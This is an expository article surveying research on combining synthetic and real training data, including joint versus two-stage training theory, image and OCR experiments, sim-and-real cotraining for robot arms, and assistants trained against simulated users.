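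| Synthetic share | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 48% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 55% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 71% | 73% |

As in Ashok and May's experiments, the first real examples helped most, with the first 5% giving about two thirds of the whole gain. But 5% of this training set is about 25,000 images, 200 times as many as the 125 human examples that helped with questions and claims. Accuracy was still rising at the largest real share tested, whereas Ashok and May's scores were roughly flat from s = 0.9 down to 0. Computer drawings probably differ more from scanned patents than GPT-3.5's questions differ from human ones. Adding real images, however, made all three models about 10 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean computer drawings.

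Most of these experiments mixed real and synthetic data throughout training. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found that this leaves a lasting error, which two-stage training can reduce.

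## Whether synthetic data should come first or be mixed in throughout

Joint training can leave a lasting error. When synthetic and real examples give different answers to the same question, a model trained on both at once learns an answer somewhere between the two, and more training on the same mixture only brings it closer to that in-between answer. A model trained on the real examples last can move away from the synthetic answers. Li and Zou prove this for a simple kind of model in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, and work out how large the error is.

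### Why a fixed mixture leaves an error

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features. Li and Zou assume that real answers follow one set of weights and synthetic answers another, with random noise added to both. Real and synthetic examples have the same distribution of inputs, so nothing in an input shows which kind it is. This setup fits a shop that has a language model write answers to real customers' messages, but not one that simulates the customers too, since simulated messages also differ from real ones.

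The model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, the "SGD" in the title. This method goes through the examples once, adjusting the model's weights slightly after each one to reduce the error on that example. The adjustments get smaller as training goes on.

If the synthetic share s stays fixed, the avoidable error on real data has four sources. The model has not fully left its starting point, the answers are noisy, and the random alternation of synthetic and real examples pulls the weights back and forth. These three effects fade as the number of examples grows. The fourth, a steady drift towards the synthetic answers, does not. As the amount of data grows without limit,

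joint training: error → about s² · Δ²

two-stage training: error → 0

Here Δ² is the average squared difference between synthetic and real answers, excluding noise, and "about" means up to a constant factor. Raising s from 0.3 to 0.9 makes the lasting error nine times as large. Li and Zou prove upper and lower bounds that agree on this limit, so the estimate is tight. Both results assume that the number of features the model effectively has to fit grows more slowly than the number of examples.

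The online shop's simulator has an average that is off by 2 messages, so an estimate learned from simulated complaints starts the real stage with an error of 2. If each real complaint then moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the real average, the expected error after k real complaints is 2·0.9^k, or about 0.24 after 20.

In joint training at s = 0.5, half of the steps pull the estimate back towards the simulator's average. The estimate settles at an error of 1, where these steps balance the other half.

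| Real complaints used | Expected error, two-stage | Expected error, joint from the same start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

These numbers leave out the noise in individual complaints, which shrinking steps would average out. They also depend on step size. If each real complaint moved the estimate only a hundredth of the way, 20 of them would still leave an error of 1.64, so Li and Zou reset the steps to their original size when the real stage begins. Without that restart, the influence of the synthetic stage generally fades more slowly, although the error still goes to zero eventually.

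The factor 0.9^k is also the weight of the synthetic starting point in the final estimate. Two-stage training therefore reduces the weight of synthetic data as real data accumulates, as the best mixture did in the bias-and-variance example. A developer using joint training could do the same by lowering s as more real data arrives. The lasting error comes from keeping s fixed while the data grows, so it matters less to a developer with 50 real examples than to one with 50,000.

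Li and Zou tested the prediction on a small language model with 16.1 million parameters. The real text was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Another small model, DistilGPT-2, wrote the synthetic text by continuing passages from it. They tried synthetic shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and trained for up to 393 million tokens. Joint training consistently gave a higher loss on real text than training on real text alone, especially at the larger shares. Two-stage training reduced this difference, which was smaller in the longest runs.

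The real-only model had an advantage here because all runs of a given length used the same total amount of text. At s = 0.9, it trained on ten times as much real text as the others. The comparison between joint and two-stage training is fairer, since both used the same amounts of real and synthetic text.

The damage from joint training also grew with model size. At s = 0.9, language models with 30 and 51 million parameters lost more than a 16-million-parameter model in short and medium runs. A larger model can better fit both the real answers and the errors in the synthetic ones. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue at the sizes companies use.

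### What makes a synthetic first stage worthwhile

Two-stage training can avoid the lasting error and still be a waste of effort. A developer could skip the synthetic stage and train on the real examples alone. For the single-number case, Li and Zou give an exact condition under which the synthetic stage helps:

δ² + σ²/M < (w₀ − θ)²

The left side is the expected squared error after the synthetic stage, where δ is the simulator's bias, σ² is the variance of its examples and M is their number. The right side is the squared error of the untrained starting point w₀, where θ is the true value. The real stage shrinks both errors by the same factor, so whichever is smaller before that stage is also smaller after it.

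Suppose the shop's first guess at the average is off by 3 messages, and simulated complaints have a variance of 16. The condition becomes 4 + 16/M < 9, so simulated complaints help only if the shop uses at least four. If its first guess were off by only 1, no number of simulated complaints would help, because the simulator is off by 2.

When a model has many features, the synthetic stage has to improve the ones that the available real data can't quickly correct, which tend to be those that vary little in the real examples. A simulator that represents rare complaints accurately can therefore be very useful, but errors in how it represents them can do harm that a short stage of training on real data won't repair.

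Li and Zou also varied the quality of the synthetic text by changing DistilGPT-2's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random as it rises. They used 0.9 for the best text, 1.5 for the medium-quality text and 4.0 for the worst. They then trained each model on 25 to 200 million tokens of one kind, followed by up to 50 million tokens of real text. The best text lowered the loss compared with training on real text alone, and larger amounts helped more. The medium-quality text helped a little when there was enough of it. Models that started on the worst text did worse, even after training on real text, than models trained only on real text. In theory enough real text would remove the damage, but 50 million tokens did not.

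A first stage can also help by teaching something simpler than the task. Faysse, Viaud and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Instruction Fine-tuned Model Evaluation to Guide Industrial Applications*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on general synthetic instructions plus up to 1,000 human examples of a particular task. As they added human examples, the models first learned the expected format of the answers, while the quality of the answers stayed flat or fell slightly. Quality improved only after the models had learned the format, which cheaper data could have taught.

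Faysse and colleagues trained models on 100 examples written by GPT-4 before the human ones, and the models then needed far fewer human examples to do well. Synthetic examples with random labels could also teach the format. They compared their method with training on human examples alone, but did not try shuffling the same synthetic and human examples together, which might have worked just as well.

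### Direct comparisons on images

The clearest advantage for two-stage training comes from object detection, where a model finds and labels the objects in a picture. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) compared both methods using four ways of generating images and three amounts of real data. Two-stage training scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Its average lead across the four kinds of synthetic image was 9.7 points out of 100 with 2.5% of the available real images, 8 points with 5%, and 2.5 points with 10%.

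The mixtures simply combined a few real images with many synthetic ones, so the model probably seldom saw a real image. Adding more real images raised their share, which may explain why joint training caught up. Giving each real image more weight might have had a similar effect.

Another comparison used many more real examples. Chung and Wang (2026), in *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR*, trained four models to read single Manchu words from images. Manchu, now critically endangered, was one of the main languages of China's Qing empire, and most of its vast archive exists only as scanned pages. They used 60,000 synthetic images, made with digital typefaces, and 20,306 real ones from printed books, so the joint mixture had s = 0.75. Three of the models were general vision-language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the fourth, a CRNN, was a specialised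 text reader with 12 million. The table shows what percentage of 753 words from Qing manuscripts and prints each model read correctly.

| Model | Synthetic only | Real only | Joint | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 | 87.9 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Pixtral | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.4 | 70.9 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| CRNN | 64.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 95.8 |

Two-stage training did better than joint training for all four models, but only by 2 to 12 words out of 753, and the 95% confidence interval for each model's difference includes zero. Chung and Wang also warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of order. They scheduled the same number of passes over each image in both methods, but for two of the models, training on real images began from a version saved before the synthetic stage had finished. They also trained each model only once per method. The choice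 between joint and two-stage training clearly mattered less here than having real images at all.

The two methods differed more on synthetic images. After two-stage training, the CRNN read 76.9% of a separate set of synthetic words correctly, compared with 99.4% after joint training. The model had lost part of what it learned in the first stage, with almost no gain on the archive. The loss is harmless if nobody needs the model to read digital typefaces, unless the synthetic images contain words or styles that appear in the archive but not in the real training set.

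The joint CRNN read both kinds of image well, without the compromise required in Li and Zou's theory. A likely reason is that the synthetic images, though they looked different from real ones, had correct labels, so they did not train the model to misread words. But correct labels don't guarantee that joint training will do as well. When a program pastes an object into a picture, the label for the object's location is also correct, yet joint training still did worse in most of the object-detection comparisons.

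### Hard and gradual schedules

Two-stage training changes the data abruptly, and a progressive schedule spreads the change over time. Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026), in *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, tested both on models that forecast series of measurements such as electricity use and weather. They trained each model for E = 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and controlled the amount of synthetic data with a ratio r. If r starts at a and ends at b, its value in epoch e, counting from zero, is

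hard schedule: r(e) = a before the switch, and b from the switch onwards

gradual schedule: r(e) = a + (b − a) · e/(E − 1)

Going from synthetic to real means a = 1 and b = 0, and going from real to synthetic means the opposite. In most of the study, r is the number of synthetic examples for each real one, so the synthetic share is s = r/(1 + r). With that definition, the synthetic-to-real schedule starts with an equal mixture. But the schedule is described as running from synthetic to real, which suggests that r may be the synthetic share itself. Training would then start with only synthetic data. The table shows the synthetic-to-real schedules under both definitions.

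| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard, s if r counts examples per real one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual, r | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Gradual, s if r counts examples per real one | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |

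The gradual synthetic-to-real schedule came within 0.9% of joint training with a constant r = 1. The hard schedule raised the forecasting error by 23.6%, and Cazaux and colleagues call this switch from synthetic to real data catastrophic. They also ran both schedules from real to synthetic, but they report those results only in a chart.

This is weaker evidence against two-stage training than it looks, because the setting was unfavourable to it. Cazaux and colleagues attribute the result to the sudden change of data in the middle of training. The models had started from random weights and had only five epochs left to adapt. Li and Zou's analysis suggests another possible cause, which is that a later stage of training on real data corrects little if the training steps have already become small.

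The synthetic data was also a poor match for the real data, because its seasonal patterns, sudden breaks and bursts of volatility came from general formulas, not from models of the weather or electricity use. When all the real data was available, adding synthetic series made forecasts worse in 67% of trials. The comparison of schedules averages over all five forecasting models, including three that synthetic data usually harmed. A gradual schedule that only matches joint training is therefore still worse, on average, than using no synthetic data.

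### Training that ends with synthetic data

Some developers use more synthetic data later in training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a language model on data whose synthetic share rose from 10% to 32%, then 36%, then 64%, before a last phase of specialised text. The developers wanted the model to learn broadly from noisy web text and then refine its abilities on cleaner material. They also filtered the data more strictly at each step, so the effect of the order can't be separated from the effect of data quality.

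Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, tested a similar order when training models to use a computer's command line. The first stage used about 226,000 examples based on existing problems in mathematics, programming and software repair. The second used about 264,000 examples based on command-line tasks a language model had invented. The model trained in two stages solved 10.4% (±1.7 points) of the tasks in a standard test, while a model trained on everything at once solved 13.0% (±2.2).

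Those margins overlap, so the result shows only that the two-stage version had no advantage. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions in both stages and only the source of the problems differed, so the comparison was not purely between real and synthetic data. Training on the invented tasks alone gave 12.4%, so they seem to have contributed little in any order.

In a study of business databases, synthetic data helped more when it came after real data. Abolhasani and Ganapathy (2026), in *Path to Prior-Data Fitted Relational Models via Learned Latent Multi-table Representations*, trained a model to summarise records spread over several linked tables, such as customers, orders and products. A second model used the summaries to predict outcomes such as whether a customer would leave. They divided 16 real prediction tasks into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other, and then swapped them.

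The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The synthetic data came in two stages, first 500 databases with the structure of a real sales system and then 9,143 with varied structures.

| Training | First test group | Second test group |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.634 | 0.622 |
| Synthetic stages only | 0.646 | 0.652 |
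| Real data, then synthetic stages | 0.672 | 0.655 |
| Real and synthetic data shuffled together | 0.628 | 0.631 |

The synthetic stages could help after real data because the model was tested on different databases from the real ones it had trained on. Abolhasani and Ganapathy suggest that a model trained on a few real databases becomes dependent on their structure. Training on thousands of varied synthetic ones may have reduced that dependence. For the shop, this would be like training on real complaints from a shoe seller and a bookshop, and then on simulated complaints from every kind of retailer.

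The shuffled version may look worse than it should because it used only 1,400 of the 9,143 varied databases and trained for a single stage of at most 100,000 steps, whereas the ordered version had three such stages. Abolhasani and Ganapathy did not try synthetic data followed by real data, so their results can't show which order is better.

### How far a general rule holds

Training on synthetic data first and real data second has good support only when three conditions hold. The synthetic answers must conflict with the real ones or crowd them out of the mixture. The real data must come from the setting where the system will work. The last stage must be long enough, with large enough steps, to correct the first. The WikiText and object-detection results fit this rule. The Manchu results also slightly favour synthetic data first, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. Experiments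 with robot arms favour joint training.

None of the larger practical studies cleanly tests the effect of order. Such a test would give both methods the same examples and the same number of training steps, tune the learning rate separately for each, and repeat every run several times. It would also let joint training use its best synthetic share. Otherwise, joint training may do worse only because its mixture contained too much synthetic data, which a developer could fix without changing the order.

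The last training stage can have a large effect, for better or worse. In Baines and colleagues' trading-voyage experiment, a few bad examples in a late stage undid earlier training. A last stage of real data can also be too narrow. If the shop's 500 recorded complaints are all about late parcels, training on them last may weaken what the assistant learned from simulated complaints about faulty goods. Keeping some of those simulated complaints in the last stage would protect that knowledge, but would also leave a small lasting error wherever the simulator is wrong.

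Chung and Wang advise developers to test the combination on their own model instead of copying one that worked for another model. The shop would hold back some recorded complaints, train one assistant each way, and compare the two on the held-back complaints.

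## Robot arms trained on simulated and real demonstrations

Robot arms can learn a task by imitating people. A person steers the arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and each recording is one demonstration. Training then produces a policy, a model that turns camera images into movements like the demonstrated ones. Real demonstrations take a lot of labour because someone has to operate the arm and put the objects back every time, while a simulator can supply thousands. Experiments with robots have mostly favoured training on synthetic and real data together, although in theory a model should train on the synthetic data first and the real data last.

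### Pushing a block into place

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a single task in detail. A robot arm used a cylinder to push a T-shaped block across a table into a target position, guided by one camera overhead and another on its wrist. A person recorded the real demonstrations. For the simulated ones, a planning program computed efficient pushes and a simulator generated the matching camera images. The simulated demonstrations therefore differed from the real ones in appearance, physics and style of movement.

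The researchers trained diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of movements. Training adds random noise to the demonstrated movements and measures how well the policy predicts that noise. If L_real and L_sim are the average prediction errors on the two kinds of data, training reduces

L = (1 − s) · L_real + s · L_sim

Wei and colleagues use α for the real share in this formula, which means s = 1 − α. In practice, they drew each training example from the simulated set with probability s, so s is the simulated data's share by weight. With 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, for example, s = 0.25 gives each real demonstration 30 times the weight of a simulated one.

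Researchers trained robot arm policies on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations combined with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, mixed in several proportions. They tested each policy 20 times on the real arm.

| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data alone | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | no improvement possible |

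With 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture did better than real data alone. With 150, the mixtures did slightly worse, but by less than the margin of error. Success fell sharply as the real share approached zero, much as Ashok and May's scores did when they removed the last human examples.

A score of 14 out of 20 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the benefit of mixing. But neither problem could plausibly explain a rise from 2 successes to 14.

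The researchers replaced the real world with a target simulator so that they could run more tests, up to 200 per policy. Its lighting and physics differed from those of the simulator that supplied the synthetic data. Success rose and then levelled off as they increased the synthetic demonstrations from 100 to 4,000. Only more demonstrations from the target simulator raised this limit.

They also measured how far the policies' movements were from a person's on demonstrations kept out of training. The average squared error roughly followed

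error ∝ N_sim^−0.285 · N_real^−0.587

where N_sim is the number of synthetic demonstrations and N_real the number from the target simulator, which stand in for real ones. Doubling N_real cuts the error by about a third, and doubling N_sim cuts it by 18%. A team with 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations could therefore record 50 more real ones or generate about 6,300 more simulated ones for the same improvement. Generating them may well be cheaper, but the error seemed to flatten at the largest values of N_sim, so the formula probably overstates what further simulation would achieve.

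### Why perfect rendering did not help

When Wei and colleagues also made the synthetic images look exactly like those from the target simulator, the success rate fell slightly. The two simulators still had different physics, so the correct movement for the same image could depend on which simulator it came from. With matching images, the policy had no information about which movement was correct.

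Labeling each example with its source restored the lost performance. When the researchers gave both simulators the same physics, matching the images improved the policy, because the source no longer mattered.

The policies trained for the real arm also encoded whether an input was simulated or real. The researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two using only a policy's internal activations. These classifiers were 100% accurate on the encoded images and 74% to 93% accurate on the activations just before the policy's output. The presence of this information so close to the output suggests that the policies used it.

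Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain these results through representations, the lists of numbers in which a policy encodes what its cameras show. They describe three possibilities:

- **Disjoint:** simulated and real scenes have very different representations. The policy treats them as unrelated, so simulation teaches it nothing about the real task.
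- **Aligned but distinguishable:** similar scenes have similar representations, but a difference still marks the source. The policy can use what it learned in simulation and adapt its movements to real physics.
- **Overlapping:** the representations are the same. The policy mixes up movements suited to simulation with movements suited to reality.

A formula for the ideal diffusion policy shows why the aligned case works best. At each step of refinement, the policy averages the directions suggested by the real and simulated demonstrations. The real ones get the weight

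(1 − s) · p_real / ((1 − s) · p_real + s · p_sim)

Here p_real measures how closely the current scene and the unfinished movement match the real demonstrations, and p_sim does the same for the simulated ones. The table uses invented values for both, with s = 0.9.

| Situation | p_real | p_sim | Weight of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint, no similar real demonstration | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Aligned, similar real demonstration | 1 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
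| Aligned, no similar real demonstration | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Overlapping, similar real demonstration | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the aligned case, the policy mainly follows real demonstrations where they exist and simulated ones where they don't. In the disjoint case, it has to rely on a real demonstration that matches the situation poorly. In the overlapping case, it mostly follows simulated demonstrations even when a real one covers the situation.

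*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that seemed to switch between what it had learned from real and simulated demonstrations while picking objects off a conveyor belt. In one run, it reached for an object much as a person would and missed, then chased the object along the belt with the faster, more direct motion typical of its simulated demonstrations. The real data contained few such recoveries because the researchers had discarded people's failed attempts. They present the run as an illustration, because it is hard to prove which data a movement came from.

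Lei and colleagues tested their account on three tasks: fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away. Each task had 50 human demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones. In most settings, policies with better-aligned representations succeeded more often. The exception was when two simulators differed only in physics, not appearance. In that setting, closer alignment was sometimes associated with lower success. On two of the three tasks, policies also did worse in that setting than when the simulators differed in both physics and appearance, which is consistent with the results on perfect rendering.

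They then combined source labels with a training method that brings the remaining parts of the representations closer together. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials on a real robot, using the best of three proportions of synthetic data for each method and task.

| Task | Real data alone | Joint training | With labels | With labels and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut | 11 | 17 | 15 | 20 |
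| Putting a mug away | 8 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Hanging up a mug | 6 | 13 | 14 | 17 |

Labels alone made almost no difference, probably because real and simulated images are already easy to tell apart. The combination did better on all three tasks, although a lead of three or four successes in 30 is weak evidence for any single task.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) trains on simulated data only at the high noise levels of the refinement process, where a policy learns the general plan of a movement. The policy learns the fine details from data from the target setting. On the block-pushing task with two simulators, this method did better than the best ordinary mixture.

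### Joint training compared with simulation first

Wei and colleagues found that joint training beat training on simulation first and real data second. Training a jointly trained policy further on real data alone did not consistently improve it. Lei and colleagues made the same comparison and report these success rates:

| Task | Simulation first, then real | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut | 0.77 | 0.925 |
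| Putting a mug away | 0.215 | 0.495 |
| Hanging up a mug | 0.225 | 0.26 |

The fractions are consistent with 200 trials per test. Only the simulated experiments used that number, so a target simulator probably stood in for the real world here too. The difference on the last task would then be 7 trials out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

The theory that favours two-stage training doesn't fit this case well, because camera images show whether an example is simulated or real. A jointly trained policy can therefore learn a different response for each source. Its training also continues to include simulated scenes that the real demonstrations don't cover. A policy trained in two stages may forget how to handle those scenes during the last stage, on 10 or 50 real demonstrations.

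The comparison by Wei and colleagues may still understate what two-stage training can do, because they cut the learning rate tenfold for the real-data stage, which needs large steps according to the theory.

Training on simulated demonstrations first can work better than using none. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a low-cost arm to move a chess king between squares named in a written instruction. They started from π0.5, a policy already trained on data from many robots. With 128 real demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 18 of 25 trials if it had first trained on 10,000 simulated ones, and in 2 if it had not. With 256 real demonstrations, successes ranged from 14 to 17 with simulated training and from 5 to 10 without it. They did not try training on both kinds of data together, so their results show that simulation helps but not whether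 it is best to train on it first.

### A recipe for joint training

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested joint training on a wider range of tasks, using a robot arm in a kitchen, with 50 real demonstrations per task, and a humanoid robot at a table, with 20.

The researchers compared two kinds of simulation. "Digital cousins" are simulated scenes with the same robot, goal and types of objects as the real task, but they don't copy the room or objects exactly. The other kind was a general collection of simulated tasks, which developers had built without these real tasks in mind. For both, people recorded some demonstrations in the simulator. A program then cut them into segments, shifted the segments to fit new object positions and joined them into thousands of new demonstrations. The table gives success rates on the real robots, in per cent.

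| Task | Real data alone | With digital cousins | With general simulations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44 | 67 | 58 | 72 |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38 | 72 | 53 | 72 |
| Arm: close a cabinet door | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65 | 95 | 80 | 85 |
| Humanoid: move a milk carton | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Humanoid: pour out a ball | 65 | 85 | 70 | 90 |

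Adding both kinds of simulation raised the average from 45.3% to 83.2%. The cabinet door task accounts for a good part of this gain, and without it the averages are about 52% and 80%. Even the general simulations helped on every task, so a simulator can be useful without closely matching the real scene.

Simulation also helped in situations missing from the real demonstrations. The researchers removed every real demonstration in which the object started in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with objects placed there. Digital cousins, which still covered those positions, raised success from 43% to 100% on the humanoid and from 11% to 28% on the arm.

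The best synthetic share was very high. For the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, s = 0.99 gave 95% success. An equal mixture did worse, and raising s to 0.995 and 0.999 reduced success to as low as 60%. Maddukuri and colleagues use α for the synthetic share, while the block-pushing study uses it for the real share, so copying α = 0.99 from one study to the other would reverse the proportions of real and synthetic data.

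In the simulated tests by Lei and colleagues, the best synthetic shares lay between about 0.7 and 0.98. The top of this range is what results from pooling their 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations without reweighting. If simulated demonstrations outnumber real ones by more than five to one, they advise searching between

s = 1 − √(N_real/N_sim) and s = N_sim/(N_real + N_sim)

For the cup task, the rule gives a range of 0.86 to 0.98, just below the best value of 0.99. One of the successful block-pushing policies was trained on 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations with s = 0.25, far below the rule's range of 0.84 to 0.98. The rule is a reasonable place to start a search, but values still need to be tested on the robot.

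### Physical and visual gaps

Developers also have to decide which parts of the simulator to improve. In the block-pushing study, Wei and colleagues changed one property of the synthetic data at a time, such as the colours, the camera angle or the block's centre of mass. Success depended heavily on the physics and on whether the synthetic data showed the same task, and least on a uniform shift in colour. Matching the physics exactly made the policy 15.5% better than the smallest mismatch they tested.

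However, no common unit exists for comparing a block whose weight is 3 centimetres off centre with a camera turned by a few degrees. Pushing also depends on friction and balance more than many tasks do, because the arm never holds the block. The camera mattered a great deal in the household tasks of Maddukuri and colleagues, where leaving the simulated camera in its default position lowered success from 95% to 70% on the cup task and from 67% to 56% on the sink task. An approximate match was enough for the humanoid, whose real camera had a fisheye distortion that the simulated one lacked.

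Liu and colleagues tested separately how the accuracy of a simulator and the style of the movements in it affect robot training. The task was to pick objects off a moving belt with a robotic hand and sort them by colour. With 100 real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded 52% of the time. Adding 1,500 simulated ones raised this to 86% when the simulator was based on careful measurements of the cameras, objects and motors and its movements came from human demonstrations. On average, the accurate simulator added 18 percentage points and the human-like movements added 10. They tested each policy only 50 times, so many of the differences could be due to chance. They also improved the images and the physics together, so they can't say which helped.

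A small physical error in a simulation can also make its test results misleading. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put a single object into a bin in all 9 simulated trials but in only 3 of 9 real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so it was easier to knock out of place.

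Some tasks may not need simulated physics. In *Real2Render2Real*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) scanned objects with a smartphone and filmed a person moving them once. Their software generated thousands of varied images and robot movements in which the objects follow adapted versions of the filmed path. Policies trained on this data could match policies trained on 150 real demonstrations. The method assumes rigid or jointed objects that move slowly enough for momentum not to matter, so it would suit moving a mug better than handling a ball that is rolling off a table.

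### Newer systems and reinforcement learning

HyperSim, a system from Huawei's cloud division, uses joint training to teach a humanoid robot a sorting task, moving an object from a deep bin to one beside it. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the following results for their stronger policy, with 20 trials for each type of training.

| Training data | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
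|---|---|---|
| 35 real demonstrations | 70% | 70% |
| Simulation only | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 75% | 95% |

On the first attempt, the mixture beat real data alone by one trial. Its larger advantage came from retries, which fits the simulated demonstrations. These included recoveries because the developers suddenly moved the object just before the robot grasped it. When a person moved the object during real trials, policies trained with these recoveries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a jointly trained policy without them.

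Adding real demonstrations to simulated ones usually helps. In *DEXTERA* (2026), an equal mixture beat simulation alone in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other, raising average success from 29.2% to 61.9%. But in *Zero-HLM* (2026), adding 100 real demonstrations to 800 simulated ones gave 11 successes in 20 on one humanoid task, fewer than a policy trained on simulation alone achieved. The paper says the remaining difference in appearance between simulated and real demonstrations may have limited what the policy could learn from the mixture.

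Most of these experiments cover one to six tasks, often picking things up and putting them down, with 20 to 50 real trials per policy. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time could easily succeed in 10 to 18 of 20 trials. Researchers often train each policy only once, so a lucky training run can look like a better method.

Nearly all of them also use imitation alone, so the policy never practises in the simulator. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, added that practice. They first trained policies by imitation on mixed data, then by reinforcement learning in simulation. Throughout this later stage they kept imitating real demonstrations so that the policy would not forget how the real robot behaves:

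L = L_RL + β · L_real

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy's reward rises, and β is the weight of the real demonstrations. The table shows average success on four real tasks for two pretrained policies.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Joint imitation | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| Joint imitation, then reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 66.1% |

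This kind of practice requires a simulator that responds correctly to whatever the robot tries, including its mistakes. Simulators do this fairly well for drawers and blocks, but Maddukuri and colleagues note that liquids and soft objects are still difficult to simulate. People are even harder, because a simulator can't use physical laws to predict what a customer will type next.

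## Chat assistants trained against simulated users

Developers usually build a user simulator by instructing a language model to role-play a customer with a goal, such as returning broken headphones. This needs no records of real customers. A developer who has such records can instead fine-tune a model on those customers' messages, so that it replies more like a person would.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant against both kinds of simulator and had people compare the copies. They judged a simulator by how well the resulting assistant served people, whereas most earlier work measured how closely a simulator's messages resembled human ones.

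### How an assistant learns from a simulated user

Each training conversation has a goal, such as making a text more concise. Suh and colleagues had a language model summarise these goals from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Only the simulator receives the goal, so the assistant has to work out what the user wants. The two exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or each side has written five messages. Two judging models then score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, based on the conversation and the goal. The reward is their average score.

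The assistant attempts each conversation five times. If the attempts score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 7, so training makes the replies in the last two attempts more probable and those in the first two less probable. Scores further from the average lead to larger changes. The simulated user has to be of the same type in all five attempts. Otherwise an attempt could score lower than the others only because its user was impatient.

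A full training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. People in the later user study typically took 78 seconds to write a message, so at five messages per conversation, human users would have needed more than 10,000 hours to write the users' messages for one run.

### An experiment that changed only the simulator

All the assistants started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and were trained with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm. Suh and colleagues built four user simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model. The first role-played the user for the whole conversation. The second started with a real person's opening message from WildChat and role-played the rest. The third also received a randomly chosen manner, such as being in a hurry, making frequent typos or asking side questions. The fourth also started from real opening messages, but it was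 fine-tuned on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. At each turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it. Counting ties as half a win, the assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so participants showed no detectable preference between them. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with basic role-play.

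Participants often said the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gave replies that were more personal and better suited to the conversation, though some found them too long. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with basic role-play but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

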